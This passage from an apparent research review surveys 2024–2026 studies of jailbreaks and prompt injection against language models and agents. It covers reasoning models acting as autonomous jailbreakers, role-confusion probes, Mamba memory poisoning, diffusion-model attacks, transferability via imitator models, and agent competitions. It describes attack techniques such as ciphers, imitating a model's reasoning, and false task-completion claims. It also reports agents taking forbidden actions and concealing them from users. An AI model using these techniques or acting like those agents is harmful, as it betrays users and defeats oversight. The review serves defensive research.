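Each line is fitted to a single target, so the gap changes only because the attacker changes. The line therefore measures the effect of a more capable attacker, but the forecast depends on the effect of a more capable target. The forecast assumes that the two effects are equal and opposite, so that only the gap matters. Some results support this assumption. Targets within the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna families followed similar curves, and the Qwen2.5 curve predicted the results for closed reasoning models left out of the fit. Llama 3 models were harder to break at the same gap, which Panfilov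 and colleagues attribute to stronger safeguards.

The three Llama 2 chat models and Llama 3 8B didn't fit the trend. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Little of this resistance comes from capability. Vicuna 13B was built from Llama 2, and it has almost the same MMLU-Pro score as Llama 2 13B (about 0.27 and 0.26), but it is much easier to break, so the difference must come from training.

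That training had drawbacks. Llama 2 is known for refusing harmless requests, and Meta seems to have trained Llama 3 8B on examples of attacks, which may protect it only against attacks like those in the study. Meta's later models fit the general trend. Even so, the four exceptions show that safety training can outweigh a large difference in capability.

The forecast for people is the weakest part of the work. A score of 0.898 on a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how well somebody can manipulate a model. People also carry what they learn from one request to the next, and the four methods don't cover everything they try. Better methods would also change the curve. The strongest method in the study, a branching search over rewritten prompts, kept working across larger capability gaps than the others. A developer could also train a weak model specifically to jailbreak others, and its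 MMLU-Pro score would then no longer predict its skill as an attacker, although such attackers have often done badly against newer targets.

The log-odds scale also magnifies small differences between high scores. As a target's score rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the human attacker's predicted success rate falls from 30% to 11%, so faulty questions or small differences in how people run the test can change the forecast considerably. The researchers tested the open models without letting them reason first, but took the closed models' scores from published evaluations. This difference may explain some of the gap between the open and closed models.

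### Reasoning models as attackers

The attackers in those 600 pairs had lost their safety training and followed methods researchers had already worked out. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested whether ordinary reasoning models could jailbreak other models with written instructions alone. Four of them (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) each held ten-turn conversations with nine targets, pursuing 70 harmful aims. Nobody intervened once a conversation had started.

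The paper's overall success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 aims, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest harm score. Counting all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave such a reply for 2.86% of the aims, o4-mini for 34.29%, GPT-4o for 61.43% and DeepSeek-V3 for 90%. When the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, almost none produced harmful answers, so the conversations made a difference.

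Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to this kind of attack. They base this on a test in which the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 played the attacker with the same instructions. Only four of 900 replies reached the highest score. The average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 0.885, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1. But Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, averaged only 0.55, because it tended to reveal its tactics to the target and sometimes lost track of its role. Reasoning probably helped the DeepSeek model, but it didn't make every model a good attacker, and testing one non-reasoning model is not enough to show that reasoning is essential.

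The attackers also depended on people to tell them how to attack. They failed when they were given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, and the full instructions had suggested most of the tactics they used. But using the full instructions required no specialist software or training, which makes this kind of attack easy to repeat.

Hagendorff and colleagues describe an "alignment regression", in which newer models wear down the safety of older ones. This agrees with the columns of the table above, where the target stays the same and the attacker improves, but it doesn't mean that the newer models are themselves easier to exploit. Targets can also gain some protection with little effort. When the researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message the targets received, only five of 900 prompts from DeepSeek-R1 led to a reply with the highest score, though they didn't test whether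 the reminder made the targets less helpful.

### Size, training and the cost of an attack

A weak model can look robust because it can't do what the attacker wants. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by mostly testing classifiers, such as models that decide whether an email is spam. An attack adds a short string of text to the input and succeeds if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so a model couldn't seem robust just because it was bad at the task.

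The study tested the Pythia family of models at ten sizes, from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters. Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were more resistant on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest. On spam detection, the rate was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words.

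The trend was clearer for the chat versions of Qwen2.5, where the attacker tried to overcome refusals and larger models resisted better at every step. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, from which larger models seem to learn more. They also repeatedly attacked each classifier and trained it on the attacks they found. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computing power, because each example took more computation. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added text slightly forward from the end of the input, but no classifier was robust when the attacker moved it to the beginning.

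Howe and colleagues also compared what attackers and defenders get for their money. Let D be the computing power that a defender spends on this training and A the computing power that an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. For each size of model, A grew roughly as

A ∝ D^s

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by only about 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would gain ground. Larger models required more from the attacker for the same D, and the researchers think that defenders could eventually get ahead if this continues. That is a long extrapolation from spam filters. The comparison also understates the defender's position in one respect, because a developer pays for training once, while the attacker pays again for each input.

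Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, also studied the resources an attack requires, this time on chat models. They counted the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests. One attack was a gradient search, which uses the network's internal calculations to find a disruptive string of text. It needed 20 times as many operations against the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against the one with 0.5 billion. Attacks that hid the request in ready-made disguises needed only 2.8 times as many.

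Most of the 20-fold increase comes from size, since each step of the search runs a network about 14 times as large. Success rates are a better measure of the model's resistance. Within ten steps, the search succeeded on 99% of requests to the small model but only 73% to the large one. Ready-made disguises, which take less computation, succeeded on 99% and 94%, so the larger model was almost as vulnerable to them as the small one.

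The researchers also tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, at successive stages of its training. Ready-made disguises worked on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after training on people's preferences, and 90% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model's architecture and size stayed the same. Yong and Bach found a similar effect in reasoning models, where training aimed at other skills weakened refusals.

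Additional safety training didn't help against every attack either. Rewritten prompts worked for 75% of requests on a version of Qwen3 4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, down from 98% on the standard version, but vulnerability to the gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training had used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings the search produces.

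### When the more capable version was easier to attack

The effect of capability is easier to isolate inside a single network. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, usually 32 in models of this size, and produces the next token after the last one. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) added small modules that let a model answer after 15, 18 or 21 layers. Such early exits interest companies because they save computing power. They left the original network unchanged, and the later exits generally did better on six standard benchmarks. Najmuldeen and Mousavi then attacked each exit with 150 steps of gradient search on 50 HarmBench requests.

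In Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded on 4% of requests after 15 layers, 12% after 18 or 21, and 28% with the full network. In Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 36% after 15 layers and 44% with the full network, a difference of only four requests. Results were similar on a second set of 50 requests, where success rose from 2% to 28% in Llama 3 8B and from 46% to 54% in Llama 2 7B.

This is some of the best evidence that capability can make a model easier to attack, because developer, size and safety training can't explain a difference between two exits from one network. But it doesn't show that capability is the cause. The researchers trained the early exits to copy the full model's predictions on general text, so an early exit may have resisted attacks because of how it learned to copy, or because it couldn't write a convincing harmful answer.

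The choice of benchmark also affects how closely capability appears to track attack success. Between 18 layers and the full network, attack success on Llama 3 more than doubled. The model's MMLU score barely changed, from 61.4% to 62.1%, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, rose from 58.1% to 79.2%. Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe their findings as associations from a single attack.

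Size had a similar effect in some of DeepSeek's models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five distilled models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*. A gradient search succeeded 33.4% of the time on the smallest model and 55.3% on the largest, though the rate dipped at 14 billion. OpenAI's models mostly showed the opposite. Plain harmful requests, with no attack, succeeded 33.8% of the time on the later of two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions and 9.7% on GPT-4 Turbo.

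The next table shows these results alongside those for Qwen2.5. The studies used different numbers of attempts, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Models compared | Kind of attack | Less capable version | More capable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 7B | Gradient search | 99% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 7B | Prompts rewritten by a model | 99% | 97% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 1.5B and 32B | Gradient search | 33% | 55% |
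| Distilled DeepSeek, 1.5B and 32B | Prompts rewritten by a model | 28% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo | Prompts rewritten by a model | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo | Branching search, reused from other models | 48% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B, 15 layers and all 32 | Gradient search | 4% | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B, 15 layers and all 32 | Gradient search | 36% | 44% |

The same kind of search became less successful as Qwen2.5 grew and more successful as the distilled DeepSeek models grew, so size alone can't explain the results. The team that tested the GPT and DeepSeek models credits OpenAI's safety training, which is plausible, since the distilled models answered 34% to 42% of harmful requests without any attack. In a model with few safeguards, greater size may mainly add the ability to complete harmful requests that a smaller model would fail at, while a model with good safety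 training also gets better at refusing as it grows. GPT-4 Turbo's result against the branching search shows that even with good safety training, a more capable model can be more vulnerable to a particular attack.

### What a successful attack yields

A success rate counts answers that a judge considers harmful, but an attacker also wants them to be right. The 28 jailbreaks with which Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, measured the jailbreak tax came mostly from people who had tried to break the company's safeguards, and 19 of them put the question in some kind of cipher. The researchers applied each jailbreak to five sets of biology and science questions, all harmless, and compared the answers with those to the same questions asked normally. For each set, the tax is

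1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

The table shows the least capable model and the most capable configuration, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. The jailbroken figures are averages over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
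| Recall of biology (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT Text) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Cloning DNA (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

On GPQA Diamond, for example, Haiku's tax is 1 − 39.1/64.6, or about 39%. The average tax over the five sets falls from 33.1% for Haiku to 7.7% for Opus. Most of Opus's tax comes from the cloning questions, without which its average would be about 3.5%. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model from 2025.

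The jailbreak tax shrinks largely because more capable models are better at decoding disguised prompts. In a check of GPQA Diamond transcripts from three models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku couldn't. The same ability made GPT-4 easier than GPT-3.5 to attack with Base64 prompts. It determines both whether a coded attack can work and how good the resulting answer is. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced Haiku's performance considerably, but reduced every larger model's performance much less.

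Time to reason also lowers the tax. Opus 4.6 had an average tax of about 11% without extended thinking, based on the published accuracies, compared with 7.7% at its highest effort. The tax was higher on questions that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where reasoning hardly improves a model's score. Longer jailbreaks also tended to have a higher tax. Zhu and colleagues suggest that following a complicated jailbreak uses up effort that the model needs for the question, and that small mistakes build up over several steps. They didn't test this explanation directly, and five sets of questions are too few to establish the pattern.

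On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 is more accurate than Haiku 4.5 and loses less of its accuracy when jailbroken. Jailbreaks would therefore have to succeed about 55% less often on Opus to yield the same number of right answers. That figure understates the difference, because each question has four options and random guessing is right a quarter of the time. If wrong answers come from random guessing, jailbreaking removes about 64% of the right answers Haiku gets without guessing, and about 8% of Opus's.

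These figures don't apply to every kind of jailbreak. In 2025 work that Zhu and colleagues summarize, Nikolić and colleagues found taxes from almost nothing to over 90% on earlier models. The highest came from attacks in which another model rewrites the request, probably because rewriting can change its meaning. Two of the four methods in the study of 600 pairs work this way, so its success rates may overstate what those attackers would have gained. Zhu and colleagues didn't test such attacks, so their results don't show whether that tax has fallen too.

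They also studied only Claude models, and assumed that accuracy on harmless questions is a fair guide to accuracy on harmful ones. In a preliminary test, they used longer research tasks that required an agent to use tools and direct other agents. A version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals scored 40% lower on average under nine jailbreaks than it did without them. Early mistakes may have more chances to spread in long tasks. But the researchers had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to this setting, and a more careful attacker might lose less performance.

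## 2026: looking for the boundary inside the model, and in other architectures

A success rate measures how often a model follows a planted instruction, but not why. The model may represent the instruction as coming from its user, or it may represent it as coming from someone else and follow it anyway. In 2026, some researchers tried to distinguish these failures by examining activity inside the network. Others tested whether models with architectures that differ from the ordinary transformer had the same weaknesses.

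### A probe for who is speaking

Ye and colleagues built a "role probe". A probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes for each token, to predict something about the text. This one predicts whether the text's role is system, user, chain of thought, assistant or tool.

The obvious way to train it would be on ordinary conversations. But users' messages sound like requests, and chains of thought sound like someone working through a problem, so a probe could score well by learning the style and ignoring the tags. Ye and colleagues removed this shortcut:

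1. They took 250 passages of web text that had nothing to do with chatbots.
2. They made five copies of each passage, identical except for the role tags around it.
3. They ran the copies through the model and recorded its activity at every token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. They trained the probe to predict from this activity which tags had surrounded the passage.

The wording is the same in all five copies, so it can't help the probe. Only the change that the tags cause in the network's activity can. The researchers also added filler text where needed, so that a passage's position in the stream wouldn't give the answer away. For a token with activity h, the probe's score for role r is

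P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / (sum of the same expression over all the roles)

where w_r and b_r are numbers that the probe learns for each role.

### When style and tags disagree

The researchers then ran the probes on 200 real conversations, first with the correct tags and then with everything inside tool tags, as if it had come from a web page. If the tags alone determined the scores, the users' messages should have dropped to a "user" score of about zero in the second test.

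| Model | "User" score, user tags | "User" score, tool tags | "Tool" score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some effect. In the Qwen model, they lowered the ratio of the user score to the tool score from about 20 to 1 to about 4 to 1. But the probe still scored text that sounded like a user's as mostly user text.

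The same happened with a model's own reasoning. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the probe scored gpt-oss-20b's chain of thought as 85% reasoning with the right tags, 83% with no tags and 85% inside user tags. The probe had only learned to detect tags, so the high score without tags suggests that style and tags change the network's activity in much the same way. For system text, position mattered most. Untagged text at the start of the stream scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

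A low tool score doesn't prove that the network no longer represents the tag, because a different classifier might still detect it. In the ASIDE models, a classifier could distinguish instructions from data, yet the models still followed some planted instructions.

### From confusion to obedience

To test whether role confusion predicts behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarize web pages containing a planted command to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They kept the command the same but framed it in 212 ways, some of which misstated who had written it. Across 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

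Framings that claim to come from the user might make better attacks for reasons unrelated to what the probe measures. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that controlled for the role each framing claimed. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the user score still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, enough to raise a 20% chance to about 31%.

All 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to hijack. In a separate test, it followed 26% of plain injections, while the other models followed at most 2%. The rise from 2% to 70% may therefore not generalize well to models that follow almost no injections.

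Those other models were, however, vulnerable to text that imitated a model's own reasoning. Adding it to the planted commands raised their success rate to between 56% and 70%. The imitation also worked as a jailbreak, succeeding about 60% of the time on average across six OpenAI models that refused almost all the same requests without it. Rewording the imitation in a plainer style, without changing its argument, cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

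This is good evidence that style matters, but weaker evidence that internal confusion causes the obedience, because new wording can change much else in the network besides the role score. A more direct test would change the internal activity without changing the words, as Zverev and colleagues did when they restored the ordinary embeddings of planted instructions. The probes also cover only four open models, with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, and rely on the assumption that each role corresponds to a direction in the network's activity.

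### Noticing an attack and following it anyway

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal activity, including a version of the role probe. They tested a Qwen and a Gemma model, each on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts.

A detector can look better than it is if attacks and harmless texts come in different formats, because it may learn to recognise the format. Gupta and Tembey put both into the same template. They measured how often each detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The role probe scored 0.71 on Qwen and 0.77 on Gemma. They warn that detection can depend strongly on the template, but they published scores only for matched texts, so it's unclear how much the matching lowered the scores.

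They also scored the attacks that succeeded separately from those that failed, comparing both groups with the same harmless texts.

| What the detector reads | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving to the outside text | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Signs of exposure to an injection, just before the reply | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
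| Resemblance to system text (the role probe) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Concepts related to attacks | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Presence of an injection, at the end of the prompt | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The first three detectors did better on attacks that succeeded, which fits the idea that the model had given the planted text too much authority. The last two did better on attacks that failed, perhaps because an obvious attack is easy for both the detector and the model to spot.

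This support is indirect for role confusion, though. Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to system text rather than user text, and put the outside material in a user message instead of a tool's output. They also replaced some failed attacks with successful variants that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. These variants made up 234 of the 569 successes against Gemma, and their wording alone could raise the role score.

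Two results they cite from other researchers suggest that recognising an injection isn't enough to resist it. One detector identified injections perfectly but scored only 0.71 at predicting which of them would succeed. In the other study, Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps at which the small model Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it in the model's internal state. In 47% of them, the model wrote that there was a risk and then took an action that did nothing to guard against it. Clearer role boundaries might not have helped in those cases, because the model had already identified the risk.

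### Learned or built in

Ye and colleagues call role confusion structural. In a passage quoted on Schneier's blog (*Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, 2026), they predict "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve "genuine role perception". Role confusion can be systematic, helping every attack that imitates a trusted role, and still be a learned behavior that the network could unlearn.

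Ordinary training does little to make a model rely on tags rather than style, because when every message that sounds like a user's also has user tags, relying on style predicts the next token as well as relying on tags. Training could favour one over the other if it included examples in which style and tags disagree. Instruction-hierarchy training includes some examples of this kind, while ASIDE gives the network a stronger cue than tags. Both made injections less successful, but those results don't show whether role confusion itself decreased. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to find out whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it more attack patterns.

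They do have a good argument against relying on known attacks. If a model learns to distrust any text that resembles reasoning, it has to distrust its own reasoning too. If it learns to refuse suspicious uploads, it may refuse one that its user wants. But this argument applies to teaching models to recognise attacks by their content, not to training them to rely on the tags.

One of the four models, Nemotron-3-Nano, combines a transformer's attention with a different kind of layer called Mamba, and it showed much the same role confusion as the others. Role confusion evidently doesn't require a pure transformer, though a single hybrid can't settle the question of architecture.

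### Models with a fixed memory

A transformer uses attention to look back at every earlier token. A state-space model such as Mamba instead keeps a memory of fixed size, h, and updates it with each new token x:

hₜ = Aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ × xₜ

Here A controls how much of the old memory Mamba keeps, B controls how much of the new token it adds, and both depend on that token. Mamba is not a transformer, but it is still autoregressive because it generates one token at a time.

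Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested whether such a model represents refusal the same way a transformer does. They ran the same prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba 7B, then looked for a rotation that would line up the two models' internal activity. Rotating a pattern of activity doesn't stretch or bend it, so a good match means that the two models' patterns already had a similar shape.

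A classifier trained to spot harmful requests in a transformer also worked on Falcon-Mamba after the rotation. On the hardest category of prompts, which the researchers had held back, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for a classifier trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. Removing the rotated refusal direction made Falcon-Mamba answer requests it would otherwise have refused, while removing a random direction had far less effect.

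Falcon-Mamba is also vulnerable to an old jailbreak that controls how the reply begins. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, as one would expect if the weakness comes from continuing a text token by token. Bosco and Srinivasan reduced the rate to 5% by strengthening the refusal direction whenever a classifier detected a harmful request. An automated search for disruptive text, run against this defence, succeeded 1% of the time, down from 15%. But a fixed refusal triggered by the same classifier worked just as well, so the protection came from the classifier.

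Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, set out to exploit a weakness in Mamba's memory. A short phrase can overwrite what the model has stored. If each token of the phrase leaves a fraction ρ of the old memory, L tokens leave ρ^L. With ρ at 0.3, six tokens leave less than 0.1%. Unlike a transformer, Mamba can't look back at the earlier text to recover what was lost.

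The researchers tested this by giving models the summary of a scientific paper, then one of seven such phrases, then six unrelated summaries and some true-or-false questions about the first. They scored the answers from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. Mamba 2.8B scored 0.24 without a phrase and 0.09 on average with one. Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, didn't get worse with a phrase, but it was barely better than guessing without one. Another small transformer, SmolLM3, scored 1 without a phrase and never below 0.98 with one, but unlike Mamba it had been further trained to follow instructions. Neither comparison with a transformer is quite fair, but the result matches the mathematical prediction.

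Attention seems to protect hybrid models. Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers, still scored almost perfectly with the same phrases. Le Mercier and colleagues nevertheless argue that damage to its memory makes prompt injection easier. They compared plain injections with ones preceded by text designed to make the model abandon its earlier task.

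| Model | Plain injection | Preceded by a claim that the task is finished | Preceded by three kinds of text combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.7 Mini (hybrid) | 49.0% | 71.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% | 39.8% | 16.5% |

The combined text made injections about 1.5 times as successful against Jamba but less successful against the larger Llama, which the researchers take as evidence of a weakness specific to Mamba layers. The results in the middle column cast doubt on this. A false claim of completion accounted for most of the memory loss in their tests on Mamba itself, yet it also raised the success rate by 46% on the larger Llama, nearly the same increase as on Jamba. Jamba and Llama also come from different developers, so differences in training could explain the rest of the gap.

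### Models that fill in the whole reply

Diffusion language models are a bigger departure, because they don't have to write from left to right. They start with a reply made entirely of blanks and fill it in over several steps, using the words on both sides of each gap. If autoregression is a major cause of jailbreaks, these models should be harder to jailbreak.

Diffusion language models at first seem harder to exploit. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a gradient search against the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5, which succeeded on 16% of 100 harmful requests. Earlier work had reported about 50% for Llama 3 8B. In this test, they made LLaDA-1.5 fill in its reply from left to right, so the order of writing can't explain the difference by itself. Three other established attacks also worked less well on diffusion models than on GPT-4o.

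He and colleagues noticed that words of agreement sometimes appeared in an early draft and gave way to a refusal later. They propose that each step reduces the chance, D, that the draft is unsafe:

D after the step ≤ α × D before the step

where α is below 1. If D starts at 80% and α is 0.9 at every step, D falls to under 3% after 32 steps. If α is 0.99, D is still about 58%. This is an assumption about the model and not a law of diffusion. Their measurements support it only roughly, because they counted a draft as safe if it contained a stock phrase of refusal, and an early draft may lack one simply because the model hasn't settled on its wording.

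The protection largely disappeared when the researchers placed the harmful request inside a larger, harmless-looking task. The table gives the share of the 100 requests that succeeded against three open diffusion models.

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, just the request | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 18% | 16% | 8% |
| Request inside a larger task | 86% | 87% | 33% |

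Under the last attack, the product of the estimated α values was nearly 1, meaning the later steps hardly corrected the draft. The same approach worked on 5 of 10 requests to Google's Gemini Diffusion. This shows the model can be broken, but with so few requests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

Diffusion also creates new openings for attack. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) identified one in the way these models fill gaps. An attacker who controls the software can write parts of the reply in advance, much as someone running an ordinary model can write the first words of its reply. In He and colleagues' tests, this attack succeeded on 90% of the requests to Dream, the model that had best resisted the other attacks.

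The diffusion results are compatible with Lyu and colleagues' argument that autoregression weakens safety training, since some older attacks were much less effective. But researchers had designed those attacks for autoregressive models, and new attacks soon worked. Changing how a model generates text seems to affect which jailbreaks succeed more than whether any do.

These attacks were all jailbreaks, so they don't show whether diffusion models resist prompt injection. A diffusion model still receives its prompt as one sequence, so it too would have to learn which parts to obey.

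### Why one jailbreak works on many models

Attackers often find a jailbreak on an open model and then use it on another. This would be surprising if each model's weaknesses were accidents of its own safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for an explanation in how models represent ordinary text. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model.

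They measured similarity using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is then

(neighbour pairs in both models) / (neighbour pairs in either model)

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Every highly similar pair shared weaknesses, as did some dissimilar pairs. To test whether similarity was a cause, Angell and colleagues trained three models, each to imitate a model from another family, using only that model's answers to harmless requests. This raised one pair's similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then succeeded more often against the model it had imitated. Even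 if a company blocks harmful answers, attackers can therefore use its model's harmless answers to train an imitator and develop jailbreaks on it.

The 2026 ICLR conference version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* adds that role-play jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers, and attributes this to ciphers exploiting quirks of individual models. Ciphers may also transfer less often simply because some models can't read them.

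Weaknesses can also pass from a pretrained model to models fine-tuned from it. *One Leak Away* (2025) used a pretrained model's internal activity to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version that the predictor hadn't seen. For models built from Llama 2 7B Chat, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw deeper than gaps in safety training, and they recommend classifiers outside the model. Their experiments show that similar models have similar weaknesses, but gaps in safety training could also explain this. Models that represent text in similar ways may have those gaps in the same places, and better training could close them in all of the models. The study also can't show that a particular architecture is to blame, because all 20 models are transformers.

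The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Some researchers believe that models become more alike as they improve. If so, attackers could find fewer jailbreaks that work but reuse each one on more models. This is still speculative because the evidence comes from only three families of open models.

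## 2025 to December 2026: attack rates on the strongest agents

If similar models share weaknesses, an attack that hijacks one agent should also work on others. Gray Swan tested this on the leading agents at the time in two public competitions, where hundreds of people attacked the agents for prizes. The competitions also produced enough successful attacks for researchers to examine whether the more capable agents were easier to break.

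### Two competitions

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held the first competition in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the agent was a medical clerk forbidden to open another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every job.

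Attacks typed into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for attacks planted in outside data. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The instruction hierarchy ranks tool output below the user's messages, so it should have produced the opposite result.

The researchers re-ran 4,700 of the attacks on 19 models and compared the results with scores on GPQA Diamond. More capable models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't correspondingly more robust. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning hardly helped o3-mini.

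*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second competition, which allowed only indirect attacks. A participant planted text in something the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. For an attack to succeed, the agent usually had to take a specified harmful action and then give the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

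Even at a 0.5% success rate, attacks broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. But participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker seldom has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

The correlation between GPQA Diamond scores and attack success was −0.31 (p = 0.3). If capability made no difference, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so more capable models could be considerably less vulnerable or slightly more vulnerable. The whole interval is well below the 0.64 that Yi and colleagues found in 2023, though their models and attacks were very different. Training seems to matter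 more than capability. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although both models scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond.

Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models: 1.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. The comparison isn't quite even, because Haiku reasoned before acting and the other two didn't.

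Part of Opus's lead also comes from counting an attack as successful only if the agent's reply conceals it. When Opus took the harmful action, its reply concealed the attack only 23.7% of the time, compared with 37.1% for Sonnet and 41.9% for Haiku. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that the models took the harmful action in roughly 2.1%, 2.7% and 3.1% of attempts, which is the same order but with much smaller relative differences. Users are better off when they can see that something went wrong, but by then the agent may already have taken the harmful action, such as sending a password.

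### Attacks that transfer in one direction

Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two newer ones to find out which could be reused. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. The first competition had shown the same tendency.

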